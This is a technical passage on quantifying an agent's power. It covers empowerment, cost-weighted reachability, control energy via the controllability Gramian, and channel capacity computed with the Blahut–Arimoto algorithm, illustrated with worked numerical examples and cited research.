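Averaging the right-hand side over the skills and the states they lead to gives the information that the choice of skill carries about the final state. Empowerment is the largest value of this average that any set of skills can achieve.

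If each attempt is a single press or draw, an agent that presses the four switches at random needs four attempts on average to get a given outcome, while one that always presses the right switch needs only one. This is a reduction of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In the lottery, the agent needs 1,000 attempts on average whatever it does, so the reduction and the empowerment are both 0 bits.

With the noisy selector, committing to the right action cuts the expected number of attempts from 4 to 1.11, but an attempt can also end in an outcome the agent did not choose. Getting that outcome with the chosen action would take 30 attempts on average, so the saving in that case is negative. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, gives an average saving of about 1.37 bits.

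Dead ends do not make these averages infinite, because every attempt starts afresh. The result therefore relies on something like a reset that takes no time, and it measures time in attempts, not steps. Ji and colleagues also prove a similar result for an agent that never returns to the start and instead picks a new skill wherever the last one ended. For that agent, the saving is in "temporal distance", which in a world with discrete states equals −log E[βᴴ], where *H* is the number of skills the agent uses before arriving and β is a discount factor. E[βᴴ] is a discounted reachability score for a particular policy instead of the best one. The general definition of temporal distance also works in continuous spaces, where the chance of hitting an exact point is usually zero.

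Measuring time saved helps explain why doorways tend to have high empowerment. An agent in a doorway can quickly reach either room if it keeps to one direction, but it wastes time if it keeps switching direction. In grid worlds with two rooms, Ji and colleagues found that empowerment was high both at the door and in the middle of each room when attempts were short. When longer attempts let the agent travel further, empowerment peaked at the door.

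## Reachability weighted by cost and effort

The expected number of steps measures the time an agent takes to reach an outcome, but agents also spend money, fuel, effort and attention. Suppose a family could pay for a trip to Antarctica by selling its house. The family would almost certainly get there, so the trip passes almost any probability threshold, and it takes only a few months to arrange. But the trip would be worth the house for hardly any of the goals the family might have, and selling the house would rule out many of its other options. Being able to take the trip therefore adds little to the family's power.

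An option that would use up an agent's resources may still add to the agent's power. For example, a union may win a pay rise by threatening to strike for a year, even if the strike would empty its funds.

### Three ways to include cost

The simplest method is a budget cut-off, which counts only the outcomes that cost at most *b*. Another method gives each outcome a weight that falls as its cost *c* rises, such as 2^(−*c*/*k*), where *k* is the increase in cost that halves the weight. A modeller can also subtract each outcome's cost from its value to the agent and count the difference.

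Suppose a traveller has £1,000 in savings and can choose among four trips, each worth £400 to them. If a trip costs more than it is worth, they stay at home and lose nothing.

| Cost of trip | Budget of £1,000 | Weight that halves every £200 | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | 1 | 0.841 | £350 |
| £200 | 1 | 0.500 | £200 |
| £900 | 1 | 0.044 | £0 |
| £1,100 | 0 | 0.022 | £0 |
| Total | 3 | 1.407 | £550 |

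Under the budget, the £900 trip counts as much as the £50 trip, although the £900 trip would use up nearly all the traveller's savings, and the £1,100 trip doesn't count at all. A probability threshold produces the same kind of jump. The weight has no jump, but somebody has to choose *k*. Subtracting the cost requires a value for every outcome.

If the model's states include the traveller's bank balance and nobody will lend them money, the £1,100 trip is already impossible, so no cut-off is needed to exclude it. A separate budget matters when the agent could exceed it by doing something ruinous, as the family could.

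Budgets also affect reliability, because agents can often pay for a better chance of success. Suppose a courier charges £20 and delivers a document with probability 0.9. An agent with a budget of £30 can hire only one courier, so its attainment probability is 0.9. With £40, it can hire two independent couriers to carry separate copies, which raises the probability that at least one copy arrives to 0.99.

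A shared budget also means that the bits from separate choices no longer sum to the total. A shopper who can buy or leave each of ten items has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible baskets, or 10 bits. If each item costs £60 and the shopper has £100, only 11 baskets are affordable, or about 3.5 bits, even though the shopper can afford any single item.

### Kalman's test and the energy it leaves out

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other systems, has both a yes-or-no test of reachability and a precise measure of its cost. The standard model is

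d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu*,

where *x* lists the *n* quantities that describe the system's state and *u* is the agent's input. The matrix *A* describes how the system changes by itself, and *B* describes how the input pushes it.

Rudolf Kalman's test puts several matrices side by side:

*K* = [*B*, *AB*, *A*²*B*, …, *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*].

The columns of *B* are the directions in which the input pushes the system directly, the columns of *AB* are the directions in which those pushes then carry it, and so on. The agent can steer the system from any state to any other exactly when *K* has rank *n*, meaning its columns cover all *n* dimensions. For example, the input to a motorised trolley changes its velocity, and its velocity changes its position. These two directions cover both dimensions of the trolley's state, so the agent can bring it to any position and velocity.

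The test does not measure how hard the agent has to push. Control theorists define the energy of an input as its square added up over time, and they find the least energy needed with a matrix called the controllability Gramian:

*W* = ∫₀ᵀ e^(*At*) *BB*ᵀ e^(*A*ᵀ*t*) d*t*.

The least energy needed to bring the system from zero to state *x* at time *T* is *x*ᵀ*W*⁻¹*x*. The inverse *W*⁻¹ exists exactly when the system passes Kalman's test.

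Suppose an agent has two separate inputs and one unit of time. Each unit of the first input moves the system by 1 in one direction, while each unit of the second moves it by only 0.001 in another. These numbers are the gains. The Gramian has 1 and 0.000001 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so a displacement of one unit costs

- 1² / 1 = 1 unit of energy in the first direction, and
- 1² / 0.000001 = 1,000,000 units in the second.

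Both directions pass the test. The second would fail only if its gain were exactly zero, just as an outcome drops out of the outcome count only if its probability is exactly zero. With one unit of energy, the agent can reach any point in an ellipse a thousand times as long as it is wide.

The energy needed also depends on the time available. Moving the trolley one metre in *T* seconds, from rest to rest, takes at least 12/*T*³ units. That is 0.012 units for ten seconds, 12 for one second and 12,000 for a tenth of a second, but Kalman's test gives the same result for all three.

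### Networks that pass the test

*Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control* (Sun and Motter, 2013) uses a chain to show how far the test and the Gramian can differ. The agent drives the first node, the first node drives the second, and so on. The trolley is a chain of two nodes. For the paper's chain, *K* is the identity matrix, which is as far from failing a rank test as a matrix can be. The table gives the least energy, calculated from the Gramian, needed to move the last node by one unit in one unit of time, with every other node ending at zero.

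| Nodes in the chain | Least energy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 720 |
| 5 | 25 million |
| 10 | 6 × 10²¹ |

Sun and Motter then simulated random networks, typically with 100 nodes and an average of ten links per node. In theory, an agent could steer any of these networks by driving a single node. For each network, they randomly picked which nodes to drive, computed the least-energy input, and counted the attempt as a success if the computed final state was within a millionth of a unit of the target. The success rate was zero when they drove few nodes and rose abruptly to nearly one when they drove about 20% of the nodes. The rise was sharper in larger networks.

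The attempts failed because of rounding errors. When some directions take vastly more effort than others, a computer cannot invert the Gramian accurately. More precise arithmetic helps little, because the spread in effort grows exponentially as the number of driven nodes falls. The networks were also linear, free of noise and fully known, so an agent that has to calculate its inputs would face at least this difficulty in a real network of the same kind.

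The computed routes were also extremely long, averaging about 100,000 units to reach a target only 0.01 units away when 15 of 100 nodes were driven. Detours are necessary for the same reason that a moving trolley has to stop and reverse to reach a point just behind it.

Yan, Ren and colleagues (2012), in *Controlling complex networks*, studied how much energy it takes to steer a whole network to a target state by driving one node. They compared the easiest direction, which needs the least energy, with the hardest, using networks of 500 nodes for the easiest and 20 nodes for the hardest. When the time allowed, *T*, was short, the energy for the easiest direction was proportional to 1/*T*, whichever node they drove. The energy for the hardest was roughly proportional to 1/*T*³⁶. Halving the time therefore doubles the energy needed in the easiest direction and multiplies it by about 69 billion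 in the hardest.

Extra time does not always help. If every part of the network tends to drift away from the target, even the lowest energy needed to reach it levels off above zero as the time allowed increases. If every part drifts towards the target, even the highest energy needed falls towards zero, but the network would then reach the target without the agent. So a low energy requirement, like a high probability, does not prove that the agent has control.

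Driving more nodes greatly reduces the highest energy needed to control a network. *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks* (Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues, 2015) found that with one driven node, the energies needed to move the network's state in different directions spanned more than a hundred orders of magnitude. The paper tested models and real networks, including airline routes and the US power grid. When an agent drives *D* of *N* nodes, each with its own input, the highest energy grows roughly as e^(*N*/*D*). For 100 nodes, this formula taken literally gives about 10⁴³ with one driven node and 22,000 with ten.

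The largest figures are unreliable as forecasts for a real power grid because a linear model is accurate only near a system's resting point, and Sun and Motter note that the long routes leave that region. The figures do show that formal reachability is almost no guide to the energy required. *The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015) also reports that most of a large set of real networks were controllable in theory but required enormous energy. It attributes the high energy requirement to long chains and suggests adding inputs along them.

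An agent may not need to control every node. *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks* (2016) found that the energy needed for control falls exponentially as the number of nodes with a required final value falls. An agent that cares about three nodes and accepts any result for the rest may therefore need little energy to control those three. A measure that defines outcomes as complete network states would not capture this.

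### Cost and noise together

Calculations of control energy ignore noise, so they count every displacement as certain, however small. With noise, the agent also has to push hard enough for its effect to be distinguishable from the noise. The standard model is the Gaussian channel, in which the result is the gain *g* times the input, plus bell-curve noise with variance *N*. The agent may vary its input freely as long as the average squared input, called the input's power, is at most *P*.

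Noise alone gives the result a variance of *N*. The agent's varying input can add up to *g*²*P*, which makes the total *g*²*P* + *N*. The entropy of a bell-curve variable rises by half a bit each time its variance doubles, so the most information the input can carry to the result is

½ log₂(1 + *g*²*P*/*N*) bits.

At unit power and unit noise, the direction with a gain of 1 carries 0.5 bits, while the direction with a gain of 0.001 carries about 0.0000007 bits. The agent would need 1,000,000 times as much power to send 0.5 bits in the weak direction, which is the same as the ratio between the energies.

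Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012), in *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*, use this model to compute empowerment for a pendulum. They explain that the limit on power is essential because an agent with unlimited power could make all its effects distinguishable, so its capacity would have no upper bound. Their printed formula leaves the gain unsquared, as does the formula in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020). The gain should be squared because doubling a signal's amplitude quadruples its power. Without the square, the weak direction would appear to carry 0.0007 bits, a thousand times too many.

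An agent with several directions has to divide its power among them. The best division, known as water-filling, puts power into the strongest direction first and starts using a weaker one only when the next unit of power would add more information there. If the gains are 1 and 0.001, the agent should ignore the weak direction until its total power exceeds 999,999 units.

*Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby, 2017) combined water-filling with the Gramian to calculate this capacity for linear systems in continuous time. In its example, a longer control signal raised the capacity only up to a limit, because the effects of old inputs gradually disappeared. Researchers still use the power-limited channel to approximate more complicated systems, as in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026).

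Changing the power limit can change which of two situations has higher empowerment. Suppose an agent has a single direction with a gain of 2 in the first situation, and two directions with gains of 1.5 each in the second. With unit noise and a power of 1, the first gives 1.16 bits and the second 1.09. With a power of 10, the first gives 2.68 bits and the second 3.61. Salge and colleagues found such reversals in the pendulum. In some settings, raising the power limit created a new peak of empowerment near the lowest position, and a controller that sought high empowerment left the pendulum hanging there instead of swinging it up.

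### Empowerment within a budget

Outside control theory, a modeller can simply give each action a price. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, defines feasible empowerment in this way:

1. List every action sequence of a chosen length.
2. Add up the cost of the actions in each sequence.
3. Discard any sequence that costs more than the agent's starting budget.
4. Compute the channel capacity using only the sequences that remain.

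If four switches cost £1, £1, £10 and £10,000 to press and the agent has £100, it can afford to press only three of them, so its power is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits instead of 2.

Tsiokos tested the measure on a simulated agent that moves around a ring and sometimes suffers damage, which it can pay to repair. Across 64 combinations of damage rate and repair cost, the median feasible empowerment over two steps ranged from 0 to 2.32 bits. Tsiokos assigned zero by convention whenever the agent had no state in which it could guarantee staying repaired and solvent, so in some of the zero cases the agent may still have been able to affect its position for a while.

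Checking only the starting budget is easy, but Tsiokos acknowledges that it can underestimate or overestimate what an agent can afford. The agent may earn money along the way, or a chance event may drain its funds partway through a sequence that initially fit the budget.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) limits the average cost instead, as is done for the Gaussian channel. Suppose an agent has one free action and one that costs £100, each with its own certain outcome. Under a strict budget of £10, it can take only the free action, so its capacity is 0 bits. Under an average budget of £10, it can take the expensive action one time in ten, which gives a capacity of 0.47 bits. The average budget makes sense for a company that faces the same choice every week and can save up, but the strict budget is right for a person with £10 who chooses once.

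### Skill and attention

Calculations of this kind can overstate people's power, because people often cannot carry out the best available policy. For example, a beginner could play a sonata by pressing the same keys as a concert pianist, but does not have the skill to do it. Heitzig and Potham's measure accounts for this by using a model of how the person actually behaves. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain, it estimates how likely the person would be to attain each goal if they pursued it, without assuming that they would act optimally. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the accuracy of the model.

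Skill may reduce the effort an action takes, make the action more reliable, or both. In another of Tsiokos's simulations, actions took no effort and greater skill only reduced the number of slips. Median empowerment still rose across the three skill levels, from 0.73 to 1.00 to 1.34 bits. A model that only limited total effort would not have included this gain. A model that includes both effects must not count the same difficulty twice, for example by adding up the effort of a beginner's repeated attempts while also treating the first failure as final.

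Attention is more like a limited supply that an agent divides among its actions. Suppose an operator can open any of 16 closed valves. There are 65,536 possible patterns of open and closed valves, or 16 bits. If the operator has time to attend to at most four valves, only 2,517 patterns are reachable, or 11.3 bits. Even this lower figure assumes that the operator picks the right valves, and an operator who can make mistakes may do worse as the number of options grows.

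Watching also takes attention. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves a related result: if an agent's actions and observations share one channel of limited capacity, using most of it to influence the world leaves little for learning about the world, and vice versa. The theorem is about a formal model, so it supports the comparison with human attention only by analogy. Control energy is an even looser stand-in for human effort. Yan and colleagues suggested in 2012 that it could represent the effort of changing people's opinions in a social network, but they did not measure that effort.

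### Whether a cost scale is neutral

Counting outcomes and computing empowerment are attractive partly because neither requires a judgment about what is good or bad for the agent. Adding costs seems to require one, because somebody has to decide which costs matter and how much.

Even the example with gains of 1 and 0.001 involves such decisions. The ratio is a million to one because effort is measured as the square of the input. If effort were proportional to the size of the input, the ratio would be a thousand to one. The comparison also assumes that one unit of movement matters equally in both directions. If the first direction were measured in metres and the second in millimetres, moving one unit would take the same effort in each. The Gaussian channel avoids this second problem, since changing the units of a result rescales the signal and the noise together and leaves the information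 unchanged, but it still needs a scale for the input.

Takahashi and Hayashi show that measurements based on physical energy depend heavily on which uses of energy are counted. A robot's total may or may not include its computing, its sensors and the power it uses while idle. They conclude that such measurements are "benchmark-relative rather than universal", and recommend reporting capacity at a range of budgets along with the accounting rules.

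Costs based on what the agent dislikes are the hardest to defend. If cold water counts as a cost, a swimmer who stops minding the cold becomes more powerful, though they could already have swum across the lake. This makes power depend on tastes, which Barry's distinction between power and luck was meant to avoid. A budget in pounds or joules does not have this problem, but it raises a question of fairness, because £900 is ruinous for the traveller and trivial for a millionaire. A strict budget set by what each person owns would reflect that difference, unlike a weight that halves every £200 for everyone.

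The objection is therefore strong against subtracting prices, which requires a value for every outcome, and weaker against budgets, which require only a list of resources and what each action uses up. Leaving costs out is not neutral either, because it treats the family's trip to Antarctica as free. As with probability thresholds, the most defensible course is to report results at several levels of the budget for a stated resource.

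## Channel capacity and how it discounts unreliable actions

Channel capacity discounts unreliable actions without requiring the modeller to choose a probability threshold, discount factor or budget. An action that usually works adds more to the capacity than one that rarely works, and an action that has no effect adds nothing. The modeller still has to decide what counts as an outcome and how many steps to look ahead.

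### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. An outcome with probability P carries log₂(1/P) bits of surprise, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. Entropy is the average surprise over all outcomes *o*:

H(S) = the sum over all *o* of P(*o*) × log₂(1/P(*o*)).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.469 bits, which is lower because its result is easier to predict. The binary entropy h(*p*) is the entropy of any event with two possible outcomes, one of which has probability *p*, so h(0.9) = h(0.1) ≈ 0.469.

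Mutual information is the amount by which learning the agent's action reduces uncertainty about the outcome, or H(S) − H(S | A). Suppose the agent with the noisy selector uses each of its four actions a quarter of the time. All four outcomes are then equally likely, so H(S) = 2 bits. Once an observer knows the action, one outcome has probability 0.9 and the other three have 1/30 each, which leaves

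0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂ 30 ≈ 0.627 bits.

The mutual information is therefore 2 − 0.627 ≈ 1.37 bits.

This figure depends on how often the agent takes each action, and capacity is the largest value that any set of frequencies can give. As in the maze, equal frequencies can fall short of capacity, sometimes by a lot. In an example from Jung and colleagues, 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last action leads to a different state. Equal frequencies give about 0.08 bits, while taking the last action half the time gives 1 bit.

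Mutual information alone doesn't show control. People carry umbrellas on wet days, so umbrella use provides information about rain, but carrying an umbrella doesn't cause rain. As Klyubin and colleagues point out, mutual information is symmetric, whereas capacity assumes that the sender has complete control over the signal. Calculating capacity therefore requires the probability of each outcome when the agent freely chooses the action, not the correlation between actions and outcomes in past data.

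### Empowerment as first defined

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its own sensors. In the version they used, the agent performs a sequence of *n* actions, and the received signal is the reading of its sensors immediately afterwards:

empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing the sequence, of I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; sensor reading after step *n*).

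Because the channel ends at the agent's sensors, effects that the agent cannot perceive do not count toward its empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues illustrated this with an agent that can push a box around an open grid. The agent can reach 61 squares in five steps, so with no box its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. If it can see the box, its empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 221 combinations of agent and box positions. Its empowerment stays at 5.93 bits everywhere if it cannot see the box, although it moves the box just as much.

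This fits Salge and colleagues' aim of measuring how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly influence the world". It is less suitable for judging how much an agent affects other people, who may care a great deal about effects the agent never notices. The calculations below remove this limitation by using the state of the world instead of the sensor reading.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

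For the noisy selector, symmetry shows that equal frequencies are best. Most problems have no such symmetry, and researchers use an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published in 1972. It relies on a score for each action, called its divergence:

D(*a*) = the sum over all *o* of P(*o* | *a*) × log₂[P(*o* | *a*)/Q(*o*)].

Q(*o*) is the probability of outcome *o*, averaged over the agent's actions. The divergence is zero if an action leaves the average outcome probabilities unchanged, and large if it makes normally rare outcomes likely. The average divergence, weighted by how often the agent takes each action, equals the mutual information.

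The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every action the same frequency.
2. Calculate Q, the overall distribution of outcomes.
3. Calculate each action's divergence from Q.
4. Multiply each action's frequency by 2 to the power of its divergence, then rescale the frequencies so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat from the second step until the average divergence stops rising.

As distinctive actions become more frequent, their outcomes become more common, which lowers the actions' divergence. In the end, all the actions still in use have the same divergence, which equals the capacity. At every stage, the capacity lies between the average divergence and the largest one, so the user can tell how far off the current estimate could be.

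The table shows the algorithm's progress on the long-shot case when the gamble succeeds half the time. The first action always gives outcome 1, the second always gives outcome 2, and the gamble gives outcome 3 or outcome 1.

| Round | First action | Second action | Gamble | Average divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.126 |
| 1 | 0.297 | 0.446 | 0.257 | 1.167 |
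| 2 | 0.310 | 0.445 | 0.245 | 1.169 |
| Limit | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.222 | 1.170 |

The second action has the highest frequency because no other action can produce its outcome. The other two actions overlap, since either can produce outcome 1.

Channel capacity is hard to compute in practice because there are so many action sequences. An agent with three actions has 243 five-step sequences, and the computation in each round of Jung and colleagues' version grows with the square of that number. Their version also handles continuous states by estimating each divergence from random samples.

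### What capacity gives for the four examples

The four switches have a capacity of 2 bits and the lottery has 0, so an agent that maximised its capacity would choose the room with the switches.

A capacity of C bits corresponds to an effective number of outcomes of 2^C, so the noisy selector's 1.37 bits give about 2.6 effective outcomes. If the selector gave the chosen outcome only 26% of the time, its capacity would be 0.0004 bits and its effective number of outcomes would be barely above 1.

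The long-shot case can be solved exactly, because at the optimum every action in use has the same divergence, equal to the capacity C. An action with a certain outcome has divergence log₂(1/Q) for that outcome. Setting this equal to C for the two certain actions gives

Q(1) = Q(2) = 2^(−C).

For the gamble, the condition is

(1 − *p*) log₂[(1 − *p*)/Q(1)] + *p* log₂[*p*/Q(3)] = C.

The terms (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) and *p* log₂ *p* add up to −h(*p*), and log₂(1/Q(1)) is C, so this becomes

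−h(*p*) + (1 − *p*)C + *p* log₂(1/Q(3)) = C,

which rearranges to

Q(3) = 2^(−C) × 2^(−h(*p*)/*p*).

The three probabilities must add up to 1. Adding them and multiplying by 2^C gives the effective number of outcomes:

2^C = 2 + 2^(−h(*p*)/*p*).

The two certain actions contribute one outcome each, and the gamble contributes the last term.

| Chance that the gamble succeeds | What the gamble adds to the effective number | What it adds to the outcome count |
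|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00037 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0037 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.039 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The contribution rises smoothly from zero as *p* increases, without the jumps that a threshold produces. For small *p* it is about 0.37*p*, so capacity discounts an unlikely gamble by more than its low probability alone would. The extra discount arises because a failed gamble ends in outcome 1, which the agent could have had anyway. If failures ended in a new outcome of their own, capacity would not discount the gamble at all.

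Capacity also avoids the error of counting noise as power. If, with probability ε, a fault replaces the normal result with a random draw, even an observer who knew which runs were faulty would learn nothing about the action from those runs, so the fault reduces the capacity to at most (1 − ε) times its former value. For the faulty switches with an outcome count of 1,004, the capacity is exactly 2(1 − ε) bits. This is almost 2 bits if the fault occurs once in a billion presses, 1 bit if it occurs in 50% of presses, and 0.02 bits if it occurs in 99%.

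Small differences between actions also no longer add up to a large score. The hundred coin-tossing actions whose chance of heads ranges from 50.0% to 50.1% count as a hundred distinct options, but their capacity is less than a millionth of a bit.

### Where capacity stands among the other measures

When an agent chooses one policy and one outcome follows, the other measures bound channel capacity. The number of outcomes that meet a reliability threshold above one half sets a minimum for capacity. Capacity is at most the logarithm of the probability sum, which adds up the attainment probabilities of all outcomes. That logarithm is at most the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes.

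The last step is the easiest to prove. No attainment probability exceeds 1, and impossible outcomes contribute 0, so the probability sum cannot be larger than the number of possible outcomes.

Capacity is at most log₂ Z, where Z is the probability sum, the total of the attainment probabilities V(*o*) over all outcomes. Dividing each V(*o*) by Z gives a probability distribution Q. No policy gives *o* a probability above V(*o*), which equals Z × Q(*o*), so the ratio P(*o* | policy)/Q(*o*) is never more than Z. The divergence of any policy from Q is therefore at most log₂ Z. The policies' average divergence from the true overall distribution is no larger than their average divergence from Q, so the same bound holds for capacity.

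*Fine asymptotics for approximate simulation of symmetric channels* (2026) uses the same choice of Q to prove the bound for max-information, which is never smaller than mutual information. Heitzig and Potham prove a corresponding result for their measure of human power. Their measure is at least as large as empowerment if each goal is a single outcome, the person is fully rational and the measure does not favour reliable goals.

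The lower bound comes from Fano's inequality. Suppose M outcomes each have an attainment probability of at least θ, where θ is above one half. The agent picks one of these outcomes at random and follows the best policy for it. An observer sees the result and guesses that the agent was aiming for it, which is wrong with probability at most 1 − θ. To remove the observer's remaining uncertainty, somebody would have to tell them whether the guess was wrong, which takes at most h(1 − θ) bits on average, and then, in the cases where it was, which of the other M − 1 outcomes the agent wanted. Subtracting both from the original log₂ M bits gives

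capacity ≥ log₂ M − h(1 − θ) − (1 − θ) log₂(M − 1).

For M = 4 and θ = 0.9, the bound is 1.37 bits. The noisy selector has exactly this capacity, so it is the worst case for an agent with four outcomes at that level. This is because its errors are spread as evenly as possible. For the choice between a coin that lands heads 51% of the time and one that lands tails 51% of the time, the bound is only 0.0003 bits.

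The table shows all four measures as numbers of outcomes, with *p* = 0.01 in the long-shot case. The lower bounds use θ = 1, except for the noisy selector, where θ = 0.9. No outcome of the lottery has a probability above one half, so its only lower bound is 0 bits, or one outcome.

| Case | Lower bound | Capacity | Probability sum | Outcome count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-switch | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
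| Lottery | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Noisy selector | 2.59 | 2.59 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Long-shot | 2 | 2.004 | 2.01 | 3 |

The measures' values always fall in the same order for any one agent, but the measures can rank two agents differently. Three perfectly reliable switches have a capacity equivalent to 3 outcomes, more than the noisy selector's 2.59, but a probability sum of 3, less than the selector's 3.6.

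Capacity and the log of the probability sum are the two ends of one family of measures. Computer security researchers call the log of the probability sum maximal leakage. *Lower Bounds on the Bayesian Risk via Information Measures* (2023) explains that it describes the greatest factor by which seeing a system's output can improve someone's chance of guessing something about its secret input. *Tunable Measures for Information Leakage and Applications to Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs* (2018) defines a range of measures between the two ends and finds that which of two channels leaks more can depend on which of these measures is used.

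### Reliable choices with no errors at all

An effective number of 2.6 outcomes is odd, because an agent can only choose among a whole number of outcomes. A second kind of capacity, zero-error capacity, measures how much an agent can convey with no chance of error.

Claude Shannon's classic example has five actions and five outcomes arranged in a ring. Each action leads to one of two adjacent outcomes with equal probability: action 1 leads to outcome 1 or 2, action 2 to outcome 2 or 3, and so on to action 5, which leads to outcome 5 or 1. An observer who sees outcome 2 can't tell whether the agent took action 1 or action 2.

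To avoid all confusion, the agent must use only actions that have no outcome in common. Actions 1 and 3 qualify because action 1 can lead to outcome 1 or 2, and action 3 to outcome 3 or 4. A third action would need two more outcomes, but only one is left. A single use of the channel therefore conveys a choice between two actions, or 1 bit.

Two uses can convey more than 2 bits. The agent can restrict itself to these five pairs of actions:

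(1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 5), (4, 2), (5, 4).

For any two of these pairs, either the first actions or the second actions share no outcome. For example, the observer might confuse (1, 1) with (2, 3) after the first use but not after the second. The observer can therefore always tell the five pairs apart, so two uses convey log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, or 1.16 bits per use. Whether longer patterns could do better remained open until László Lovász proved in 1979 that they cannot.

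The ordinary capacity of the same channel is higher. If the agent uses all five actions equally often, the outcome has an entropy of log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, and 1 bit of uncertainty remains once the observer knows the action. The capacity is therefore 2.32 − 1 = 1.32 bits. The agent can convey the extra information only if it accepts some chance of error.

With the noisy selector, every action can lead to every outcome, so no two actions can be distinguished with certainty by their outcomes. The zero-error capacity is therefore 0 bits, however many times the agent uses the selector.

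### What capacity means for an agent that acts once

Ordinary capacity describes what is possible over many uses. According to Shannon's coding theorem, as summarised in *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), some code can keep the probability of error below any chosen level at any transmission rate up to the capacity, given enough uses. Over thousands of uses, an agent with the noisy selector could convey close to 1.37 bits per use with almost no errors, by choosing its actions in patterns that let an observer correct the mistakes.

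An agent that uses the selector only once has no such patterns, so it cannot reliably convey even a single bit. Its best option is to use two actions and have the observer divide the four outcomes into two pairs, which works with probability 0.9 + 1/30 ≈ 0.933.

Repetition does not always help either. Suppose a drinks machine serves the wrong drink one time in ten. A customer who wants tea today gains nothing from a pattern of button presses that would correct the machine's errors over the next thousand days. The coding theorem is relevant when the agent cares about the series of outcomes as a whole, as the sender of a long message does, but most goals do not depend on a whole series.

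For a single action, then, 1.37 bits is the average reduction in an observer's uncertainty, not the number of dependable choices. It still limits that number, because by the Fano bound an agent with a capacity of 1.37 bits has at most four outcomes that it can attain with probability 0.9 or more.

A high capacity does not guarantee that an agent can reliably produce any particular outcome. If the ring had 1,000 actions and outcomes instead of five, the capacity would be log₂ 500, or almost 9 bits, but the agent could not give any single outcome a probability above one half. It could choose very precisely which part of the ring the result falls in, which is valuable if neighbouring outcomes are about equally good but much less so if only one of them is acceptable.

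### Why reacting to events matters

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv measured the channel capacity of fixed action sequences. This measure captures all of an agent's control in a deterministic world, but can miss most of it in a world with randomness.

Suppose a coin is tossed, and the agent may then turn it over or leave it. If the agent must choose before the toss, the coin ends up heads half the time whichever option it picks, so its capacity is 0 bits. If the agent can see how the coin landed before choosing, it has one policy that always gives heads (turn the coin only if it shows tails) and another that always gives tails, so its capacity is 1 bit.

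Every fixed sequence is also a policy that ignores what the agent sees, so measuring capacity over policies can raise it but never lower it. The position of capacity among the other measures also depends on using policies. In the coin example, a threshold count based on policies is 2 even at θ = 1, which would contradict the Fano bound if the capacity were 0.

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, built a grid world to show how misleading it can be to measure power using fixed action sequences. A narrow corridor leads to an open square patterned like a chessboard. On one colour only left and right are safe moves, and on the other only up and down. A wrong move sends the agent to a corner from which it rarely escapes. Safe moves also sometimes fail, so an agent that doesn't observe its surroundings soon loses track of which colour it is on.

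Using the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, they calculated the exact empowerment of fixed sequences of one to six steps. It was low in the open square and fell as the sequences grew longer, so an agent maximising it would stay in the corridor. An agent that observes its position as it moves can cross the square safely, and the policies they trained did so. They compare this to walking around a city, which is quite safe if you look where you are going but almost certainly fatal if you follow a list of steps decided in advance.

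They also trained both kinds of agent in ordinary grids where the environment pushed the agent in a random direction after each step. The table gives the effective number of states the agents learned to reach.

| Grid | Steps | Fixed sequences | Reactive policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 6 × 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open, 10 × 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Open, 10 × 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, 15 × 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
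| Four rooms, 25 × 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

In the largest grid, the fixed sequences achieved about one-tenth as much control as the reactive policies. These estimates come from trained agents and may be lower than the true capacities, but poor training alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Another of their experiments distinguishes control from variety. The agent saw images of two handwritten digits and could raise or lower either digit by one. The program then picked a random image of each digit from a collection of 60,000. There were 3.6 billion possible pairs of images, but the agent could only choose between 100 pairs of digits. Gregor and colleagues measured an effective number of 99.5. The agent had learned to treat different images of the same digit as equivalent without being told which differences it couldn't control.

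The skills in Ji and colleagues' version of empowerment are reactive policies too. But there are far more policies than action sequences. If each of five actions can lead to any of five squares, an agent has 25 two-step sequences. A two-step policy needs a first action and a response for each of the five squares the agent might land in, which makes 5 × 5⁵ = 15,625 policies. Running the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm over every policy soon becomes impossible, so researchers train a set of policies and measure how distinguishable their results are.

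### How agents that seek empowerment behave

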